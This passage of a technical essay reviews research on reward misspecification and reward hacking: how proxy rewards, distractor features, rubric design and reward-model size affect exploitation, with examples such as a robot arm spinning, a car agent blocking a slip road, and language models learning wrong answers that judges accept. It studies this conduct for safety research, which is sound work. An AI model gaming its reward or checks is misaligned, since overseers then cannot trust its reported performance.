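The railway proxy is right about three settings out of four, and an AI that optimises it will crash the trains. The house proxy is wrong about nearly everything and loses less than 1 percent. So you can't tell how much harm a proxy will do by counting its errors or the bits it lacks. The railway proxy is also no simpler than the true values, since both are tables of four numbers. Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world, however closely a proxy is required to match the true values, a catastrophic one can meet the requirement. Their proof adds a thin spike to the true values at the worst possible state, which should, if anything, make the description longer. They call this proxy "not particularly natural".

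The step from "different" to "disastrous" therefore depends on value being fragile. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares value to a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to your friend. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind with almost all human values but no sense of boredom, which replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky also accepts that not every missing piece would be fatal, so the claim is that several pieces are each indispensable. Description length doesn't show which pieces these are or how many there are, because a missing bit could change only the last digit of a room's value or could make the difference between a rescue and an explosion.

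*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) puts the same question in terms of probability. It writes the true goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy, and considers the average of G over outcomes where M exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, that average may approach G's maximum or its minimum, and a nonzero ξ is compatible with either. In the 100-room house, ξ is never more than 1, so it can't outweigh large gains in M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the bad case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a discrepancy with complex human preferences can grow in many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

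### How many bits a safe reward needs

Marklund and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem that includes a version of fragility. They measure how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. This differs from description length because a long proxy full of random numbers carries no information about what people want. A short proxy can't carry much, however, so if their theorem applies, a very short reward can't be safe for a fully capable agent. A long one may or may not be safe.

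For the agent's expected true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the number of bits must be at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is slightly above what an agent would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to human preferences, and p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits, which is roughly the information needed to point out something safe. But the agent probably couldn't achieve any given outcome, so the designer has to supply a list of roughly 1/p alternatives. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about human preferences, or about 290 megabytes.

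The number is so large partly because the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned people hate one kind of train crash would therefore learn nothing about any other kind. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that generalisation within groups is unlikely to help much. But their extension still treats the groups as independent, and people's preferences surely have more structure than that.

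The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy. The result changes when Marklund and colleagues make the agent optimise more gently, by penalising it for moving away from a harmless starting policy. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some strength of penalty, lets the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information. This requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

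## Whether the terms left out matter to the true goal

A designer who shortens a reward may be removing something people want, in which case the argument from omission applies. The designer may also be removing something that only gave the agent more to exploit, and then the argument that every term can go wrong applies. A small model contains both cases.

### Four attributes and some distractors

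Suppose the true reward is the sum of four independent attributes, each with a variance of 1:

T = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄

The proxy adds up k of these attributes and d distractors, each of which also has a variance of 1. A distractor is an input that correlates with the true reward in the training data but doesn't cause it. For example, the length of an answer often correlates with its quality. The correlation may vanish once an agent starts maximising the distractor, and the model assumes it has.

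Only the shared attributes make the two rewards vary together, so their covariance is k. The true reward has a variance of 4 and the proxy a variance of k + d. The squared correlation between them is therefore

k² / (4(k + d))

| Attributes included (k) | No distractors | 1 distractor | 2 distractors | 4 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
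| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A proxy with two of the four attributes and no distractors scores 0.5, the same as a proxy with all four attributes and four distractors. If everything is normally distributed, picking the best of 100 answers by either proxy gains, on average, 71 percent as much true reward as picking by the true reward itself. Proxies with the same number of terms can also score very differently. A four-term proxy scores 1 if all its terms are real attributes, 0.25 if half of them are, and 0 if none are.

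A designer who already has two real attributes and adds a third term gains 0.25 if the new term is real and loses 0.17 if it is a distractor. Adding the term helps on average if the chance that it is real is above 40 percent. People who favour short rewards expect most new terms to fall below that threshold, and people who favour long ones expect the opposite.

The model does not account for extreme values. Suppose the agent finds a way to raise one distractor by 50, but doing so lowers every real attribute by 3. This raises the eight-term proxy by 38 and lowers the true reward by 12. It lowers the two-term proxy by 6, so an agent trained on that proxy has no reason to do it.

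The model also ignores competition for resources, which can break the tie in favor of either proxy. In the care home example, the robot has 8 hours to divide between four jobs. The two-term proxy includes only cooking and cleaning. The eight-term proxy includes all four jobs and four useless ones, so the robot spends an hour on each of the eight.

| Minimum time for each real job | True utility, two-term proxy | True utility, eight-term proxy |
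|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 hours | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1/64 of an hour | −8.0 | 0 |

The useless jobs waste half the day, but that is all they can do.

### Distractors and hidden features in robot tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested both kinds of mistake on simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They recorded robots acting with varying amounts of randomness, used the true reward to label the better recording in each pair, and fitted a small neural network to as many as 52,326 comparisons. They then trained a new agent on the network's reward and measured its performance on the true reward.

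In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, which the network receives as five numbers. The network also receives eight distractors, which are the target's coordinates and the angles and speeds of the joints. The learned reward ranked 96.6 percent of unseen pairs correctly. But the agent trained on it folded its arm and spun, and reached the target only 10 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for an agent trained on the true reward. Fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and by spinning, the agent could push the rotation speed far beyond anything in the data.

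On Reacher, the agent's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors Tien and colleagues left in the input. This is good evidence that extra inputs make a reward easier to exploit. A test on recorded behaviour can miss the problem, because a tiny weight on speed hardly matters until the arm spins.

Leaving out an input that the true reward depends on did at least as much damage. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and the true reward depends partly on how much food arrives and how much lands on the floor. When the reward network's input included all the relevant features, the resulting agent succeeded 97.3 percent of the time. Without information about the food, success fell to 4.0 percent. The robot still moved the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent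 of the time without that information, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the difficulty of the task. The drop may not always be this steep, because in the main experiment a reward learned from all the relevant features led to only 60.3 percent success.

Hiding the food also made the network rely more on a joint angle and on two components of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward. In the model above, k and d are separate choices, but here leaving out a real attribute gave the distractors more influence, because the network used the remaining inputs to explain the preferences.

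Two other results from the same experiments don't clearly support either side. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the main error involved an input that did matter. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. The reward was therefore highest when the spoon was behind the person's head. Counting the reward's terms wouldn't reveal this error, because the reward had the right input but used it in the wrong way.

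In the other task, scratching an itch, the agent failed even after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, made every relevant feature visible, and supplied more data and perfectly consistent preferences. Performance improved drastically when they added an input recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network could in principle have worked this out from its existing inputs. A designer can therefore make a reward harder to exploit by adding a term that carries no new information, if it saves the network from learning a complicated rule.

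### Letting training choose a sparse reward

The robot experiments came with a list of distractor inputs, but nobody has such a list for language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate distractors from other inputs inside the reward model, so that length or style can change without changing the reward. Another approach is to make the reward sparse and hope that training drops the distractors.

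Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, took the second approach. A standard reward model ends by multiplying each of a large network's internal features by a weight, and few of these weights are zero. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model computes

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

where each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the answer, and each φ is a weight that applies to all answers. Neither can be negative, and a penalty during training pushes both towards zero. The model has 1,024 factors.

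They tested their sparse reward model on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. Its reward correlated much less with length than a standard model's did (0.123 versus 0.488). However, it picked the better answer in only 36.3 percent of these pairs, compared with 33.6 percent for the standard model, so both did worse than chance.

To test for overoptimisation, they sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and picked the answer that each reward scored highest. A separate "gold" reward model, standing in for the true reward, then scored the picks. With the newer of two small Gemma models from Google, the standard reward gave its own picks the highest scores of the three rewards compared, but the gold model gave those picks the lowest. The gold model scored the sparse reward's picks highest, and those picks stayed in line with the gold model's scores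 as the number of samples grew. The gold model appears to have been trained on the same preference data as the others, so this test might not detect a bias in that data.

The gains from full reinforcement learning are smaller than the paper reports. It gives average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over two starting models on eight benchmarks. But the starting models' scores on those benchmarks average 67.5 and 62.1, not 62.83 and 55.68 as the paper states, so the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained model's answers 51 percent of the time and the starting model's 31 percent.

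Supporters of simple rewards can cite the length result and the sampling test, but the method also models uncertainty, so sparsity may not fully explain those results. Sparsity also doesn't distinguish distractors from real attributes. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds most strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since no weight is negative, that factor increases the refusal's reward.

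### Removing one bias at a time

A designer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can move the problem elsewhere. They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

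One explanation is that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. In terms of the model above, the designer suppressed one distractor and the agent turned to another.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens after the agent has trained on the corrected reward:

| True reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
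|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success, with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably separate success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. In their proof, the same correction gets identical test results with four different starting models, but after training it succeeds with one, succeeds with a side effect in another, and does harm in the other two. The tester has to measure the other biases in answers produced under the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with this evidence.

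They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. On one benchmark it cut the average correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer or shorter answers before the correction. Duan and colleagues also measured their drop from 0.488 to 0.123 on a fixed set of answers, although their sampling test goes further.

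Both sides can cite the length experiment. The penalty was an extra term and it made the model less accurate, which fits the warning that any added term can go wrong. But the reward had no separate term for accuracy or well-judged confidence, so training could sacrifice both. A designer who responds by adding a penalty for overconfidence is assuming that no other bias will then appear.

### Dropping criteria at random

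Rubric rewards allow a more direct test of whether fewer terms are safer, because a designer can delete criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) deleted a random part of the rubric at each training step and put it back at the next. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were comparable, and always kept at least three criteria.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on medical and science questions, with a weaker language model as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. With the full medical rubric, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points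 from its peak.

Dropout made the decline smaller. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
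| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline, since peak scores were about the same with and without it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Each setting had only one run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The model still trains on every criterion over time, so this doesn't show that shorter rubrics are better. Averaged over many random deletions, the reward ranks answers as the full rubric does, but no single criterion counts at every step. A model that has learned to satisfy "well organised" by opening with a bulleted summary gets no reward for that when the criterion is missing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they offer it as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

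Dropping too many criteria removes some that matter. In medicine with the largest model, dropping criteria at rates from 20 to 50 percent worked at least as well as using the full rubric, but at 60 percent the score fell half a point below the full rubric's. Yang and colleagues had expected a drop once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

Dropping similar criteria together also helps. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50 percent chance, all three are absent only 12.5 percent of the time, so a trick that satisfies the requirement usually still earns reward. Dropping them as a block makes all three absent 50 percent of the time. In the experiments, block dropout beat independent dropout in both subjects and at every model size. Repeated criteria therefore seem to be a problem in themselves, and a plain count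 of terms does not distinguish them from criteria that add coverage.

A later paper, *RubricArmor* (2026), objects that methods like dropout don't fix defects in the rubric, and proposes repairing them before training. If a rubric omits an important failure, any random selection of its criteria will omit it too.

### The same criteria, combined differently

Exploitability can also change while the list of criteria stays fixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One required the answer not to bury the advice to see a doctor in a mass of text.

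Under the usual weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters. Researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their alternative divides the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. If six equally weighted criteria are split into two groups of three, meeting a criterion is worth 1/2 when the answer also meets the other two in its group, and nothing otherwise. Under a weighted sum, it would always be worth 1/6.

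The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. The experiments scored each model in two ways. Coverage uses criteria of the kind the model trained on, and appropriateness uses physicians' criteria that it never trained on. These are the results for medicine with a four-billion-parameter model:

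| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made little difference. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and an overall score recovered slightly more. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to what rubrics leave out, since even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can favour worse answers. The new results show that how the criteria are combined also matters, at least in medicine and in everyday dialogue. In science, combining the original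 criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording also mattered there.

Supporters of simple rewards could point out that grouping criteria leaves fewer scores to collect, and that merging them all into one group scored as well on appropriateness (36.9), though lower on coverage. Opponents could reply that grouping keeps every criterion and that the failure clauses add more. Removing those clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

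No version matched the untrained model's score of 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can still gain by writing more. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. None of the rewards in the medical comparison penalized answers for taking more of the reader's time.

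## Whether larger reward models are harder to exploit

In most experiments on language models, larger reward models have been harder to exploit. There is an argument for small models, because a reward model can only learn a distractor it can represent, and small models can represent fewer accidental patterns. But a small model may also be unable to represent what people want.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

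Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true reward of 6x − x². The reward rises to 9 at 300 words and then falls, reaching −40 at 1,000 words, the longest answer the agent can write. People rate answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. The true rewards are 5, 8, 9 and 8, but someone rates the last answer 9 by mistake. The designer fits a curve to the four ratings and trains the agent on it.

| Form of the learned reward | Parameters | Length the agent chooses | Learned reward | True reward |
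|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1,000 words | 17.5 | −40 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 337 words | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Cubic | 4 | 1,000 words | 44 | −40 |

The straight line fails because it can't turn downwards, and more ratings of answers in this range wouldn't help. This failure is an example of approximation error, the gap between the true reward and the best reward in the class.

The cubic could match the true reward exactly if the coefficient on its cubed term were zero. But training bends it to fit the mistaken rating, and it rises steeply beyond the lengths that people rated. This is estimation error, the gap between the best reward in the class and the one that training picks. Correct ratings would remove it, and enough extra ratings would shrink it. Checking the fit to the four ratings would not expose the error, because the cubic fits them perfectly while the quadratic slightly misses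 all four.

More capacity reduces approximation error. But the data needed to choose a good function from a class grows roughly with the class's VC dimension, so with a fixed set of ratings, more capacity also tends to increase estimation error. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

### The 2022 scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the experiment that most later work starts from. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

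They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, and wrote d for its square root. The KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.9 for the best of 100 answers.

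The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

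To find the peak for best-of-n sampling, write the formula as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β

and the gold gain there is α²/4β. At twice that distance, optimisation has undone everything it gained. The table uses invented coefficients, with α equal to 1.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold gain, β = 0.4 | Gold gain, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
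| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.84 | 1.16 |

Halving β doubles the height of the peak and the distance to it. With the higher β, picking the best of 1,400 answers is no better than picking one at random. For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so lowering β moves the peak out even faster.

In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-n sampling, α also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning one value of α fitted every proxy. With larger reward models, the gold score therefore began to fall only after more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and interpret its decline as a gain in robustness.

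Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

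The set-up favours large proxies in one respect. The gold model is a 6-billion-parameter network with the same architecture, so a proxy's approximation error should shrink almost by construction as its size approaches the gold model's. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, which keeps estimation error down. Human judges label less consistently, and nobody knows what size of network would represent their preferences.

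### Small networks trained from scratch

Tien and colleagues found no such regular pattern in their simulated robot tasks. Their standard reward network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and they compared it with larger ones, such as one with three layers of 256. On Reacher, the arm task, the standard network has about 10,000 parameters and the three-layer one about 135,000. They trained the networks on 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons and tuned the training settings separately for each combination of network and dataset.

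Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. On Reacher with the same amount of data, the agent's performance rose at first as the network grew, then fell below what the smallest network had achieved. With 780 comparisons, larger networks made performance worse.

They also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, with a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. The result depended on which behaviour they used for the comparison:

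| Behaviour used for the comparison | Distance, smaller network | Distance, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the reward | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| Behaviour during training on the learned reward | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network matched the true reward more closely where there was data but less closely where the agent went, much like the cubic in the example about length.

These results are compatible with the 2022 scaling laws. The smallest dataset here was well below the 2,000 comparisons that language-model proxies needed to learn anything. The robot networks also started from random weights, whereas the language-model proxies had been pretrained on large amounts of text. A larger pretrained model has more capacity but also starts with better features, such as some representation of whether an answer is accurate. These better features probably explain much of the difference,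 though neither experiment varied pretraining separately from size.

### Newer tests of size

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment at a larger scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and built proxies on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

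At all three sizes, the peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. It grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40 percent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. (For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost as well.) The paper gives no corresponding law for the size of the proxy, so its results don't show whether the 4-billion-parameter proxy was harder to exploit than the smallest one.

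Their theory does include a limit that no amount of capacity can overcome. If σ is the spread of true rewards, K the largest KL divergence the designer allows, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

This holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward, so a designer with few comparisons should set a low K and stop early, regardless of the reward model's size. But the proof assumes that true rewards are independent, as does the theorem by Marklund and colleagues on how many bits a safe reward needs. The limit may therefore be too pessimistic for a large pretrained model that generalises well from some answers to others.

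Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared sizes directly. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, using the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge as labels. They then used each judge's preferences to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, and rated the results by Elo, which summarises how often a model's stories won comparisons decided by the gold judge. Among judges that gave only a verdict, those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak Elo ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719. So increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the model it was training.

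The trend was less steady among judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter judge led to a peak of 1507, and the 14-billion-parameter judge to 1451. A closer match on existing data again did not guarantee a better reward. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but they led to lower peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy gave better training results than the same judge did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

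But the gold judge may not be a good guide to writing quality. It gave only verdicts, and it came from the same Qwen3 family as all the other models. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the two groups' best stories, it preferred those from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated point of verdict-only training opened with the same line.

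### Judges with no preference training

A judge can also be an ordinary language model not fitted to preference data, which removes the estimation error that comes from a small set of labels. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used such judges to train small models on school mathematics problems. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer.

The judges stayed fixed while the trained models learned to write wrong answers that the judges accepted. For example, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted an answer in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

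Wang measured how much of each judge's initial rejection of wrong answers disappeared. The best judge would have rejected about 84 percent of wrong answers at the start but only 53 percent late in training, a loss of 37 percent. These are the losses when training a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Judge family | 1–1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7–8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 98% | 82% | 37% |
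| Llama 3 | – | 83% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 99% | – | 85% |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly reports faster hacking with a weaker frozen judge. But the largest OLMo-2 judge did no better than Qwen and Llama judges less than half its size. Across all 12 combinations of judge and model that Wang tested, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to lose less (a rank correlation of −0.69).

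*HARVE* (2026) found a similar difference between families in eight trained reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The test paired good answers with answers designed to exploit the reward. On most types of exploit, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2-reward did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family. Parameter counts are therefore more useful for choosing a model within a family than for choosing between families.

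### A larger agent is a different matter

Making the agent more capable can increase exploitation, the opposite effect from making the reward model larger. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) kept hand-written rewards fixed and increased the agent's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. For four of the five proxies that led to hacking, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain agent size, so the drop was hard to predict from smaller agents' results.

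In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and merging would leave all 20 cars travelling at 26. If the agent's car stays stopped instead, the average speed is 28.5, so the agent gets a higher reward by never merging.

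Pan and colleagues found the same tendency when they gave agents more training, finer control over their actions or better information. But larger agents didn't always hack. In the game Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. The larger agents generally flew better and did well on both rewards.

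Results for language models are mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Raychev and colleagues found that larger writers peaked earlier with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter writer and step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. With a verdict-only judge, larger writers did better.

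In some recent tests, stronger agents hacked less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never reached zero. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate under the better of two rewards fell from 25.5 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9 percent for one with 32 billion. Under the other reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were rated worse in more than half of comparisons with a baseline trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

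The likely explanation is that greater capability helps an agent with honest work as well as with exploits. In the motorway example, blocking the slip road scores higher than any honest way of driving, so a better agent is more likely to do it. In coding, a correct program passes every visible test, and a stronger agent is better able to write one. The agents in *SpecBench* all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so the stronger ones had little to gain from cheating.

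The amount of reinforcement learning a model receives affects how often it hacks, separately from its size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked far more often on identical tasks.

### Why hand-written rules can still be safer

The scaling results compare learned rewards only with other learned rewards, so even if larger reward models are usually harder to exploit, it doesn't follow that a rule with no learned parameters is the easiest to exploit. A rule such as an answer checker has no estimation error. Its only error is the mismatch between the rule and what the designer wants, which can be small for a mathematics problem with a known answer and very large for a request to write a moving story.

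A rule may also use information that the reward model lacks. Wang repeated the mathematics training with a reward of 1 if the model's final number matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. When judges supplied the reward, no combination of judge and model produced an average gain of more than 4 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter model made no clear progress with either kind of reward. The rule did better because it used the correct answer, which none of the judges had, so this comparison doesn't show that lower capacity is better.

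*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rules with learned checkers for mathematics. The learned checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the models being trained exploited them more. The rules often rejected correct answers, especially from stronger models. The paper recommends rules where they rarely reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and a combination of rules and learned checkers elsewhere. This is consistent with DeepSeek's decision to use rules for mathematics and reward models for creative writing.

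But a reward isn't safe just because it has no learned parameters. The motorway reward in Pan and colleagues' experiments was also a hand-written rule.

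## Short rewards that depend on a large judge

Many rewards for open-ended tasks are a few lines of text that a large language model applies. Such a reward is short only if its description leaves out the model. In the grid example, the instruction to the model took about 470 bits, and the model's parameters took 112 billion bits.

### Description length when the judge comes free

Conditional description length makes this choice explicit. For a reward R and some object J, such as a judge, a compiler or a world model (a program that predicts what will happen next), it is

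K(R | J) = the length of the shortest program that computes R when the program can use J at no cost

A program for R can always contain a copy of J and then use it, so

K(R) ≤ K(J) + K(R | J) + a small allowance for joining the two

A reward based on unit tests is short by this measure if J includes the tests and an interpreter. The reward "1 if the cup is upright" is also short when J is a world model that tracks cups, but it is very long for a program that has only camera pixels.

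The full figure for the judge is an upper bound, since its parameters might be compressible. Engineers often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 with little change to the model's output. This would shrink the judge to 28 billion bits, which is still about 60 million times as long as the instruction.

One can also think of K(R | J) as the ordinary description length of R in a language with the judge built in. The constant in the invariance theorem is then roughly the size of the judge, so the theorem guarantees that languages with and without the judge rank two rewards in the same order only if the rewards' lengths differ by billions of bits.

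The conditional count measures how much the designer has to write. The full count covers everything that affects the score, which is what the agent trains against. If the judge gives higher marks to answers with headings, headings are part of the reward, even though nobody wrote that down.

### Whether trained models hold the missing bits

The argument from the complexity of value concerns the full count, since Arbital limits it to goals written out in full beforehand. A language model, by contrast, was trained on a large amount of human data. A one-sentence instruction to a good judge therefore doesn't show that human values are simple, because the complexity could be in the judge's parameters.

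Marklund and colleagues proved a minimum number of bits that a safe reward must carry, and this minimum also applies to a reward combined with its judge. In the example where p is one in a billion, a safe reward needed 2.3 billion bits of information about human preferences, about 2 percent of the 112 billion bits in the judge. A one-line instruction and its judge could together meet the minimum if enough of the judge's parameters carry the right information, but meeting it wouldn't make the reward safe.

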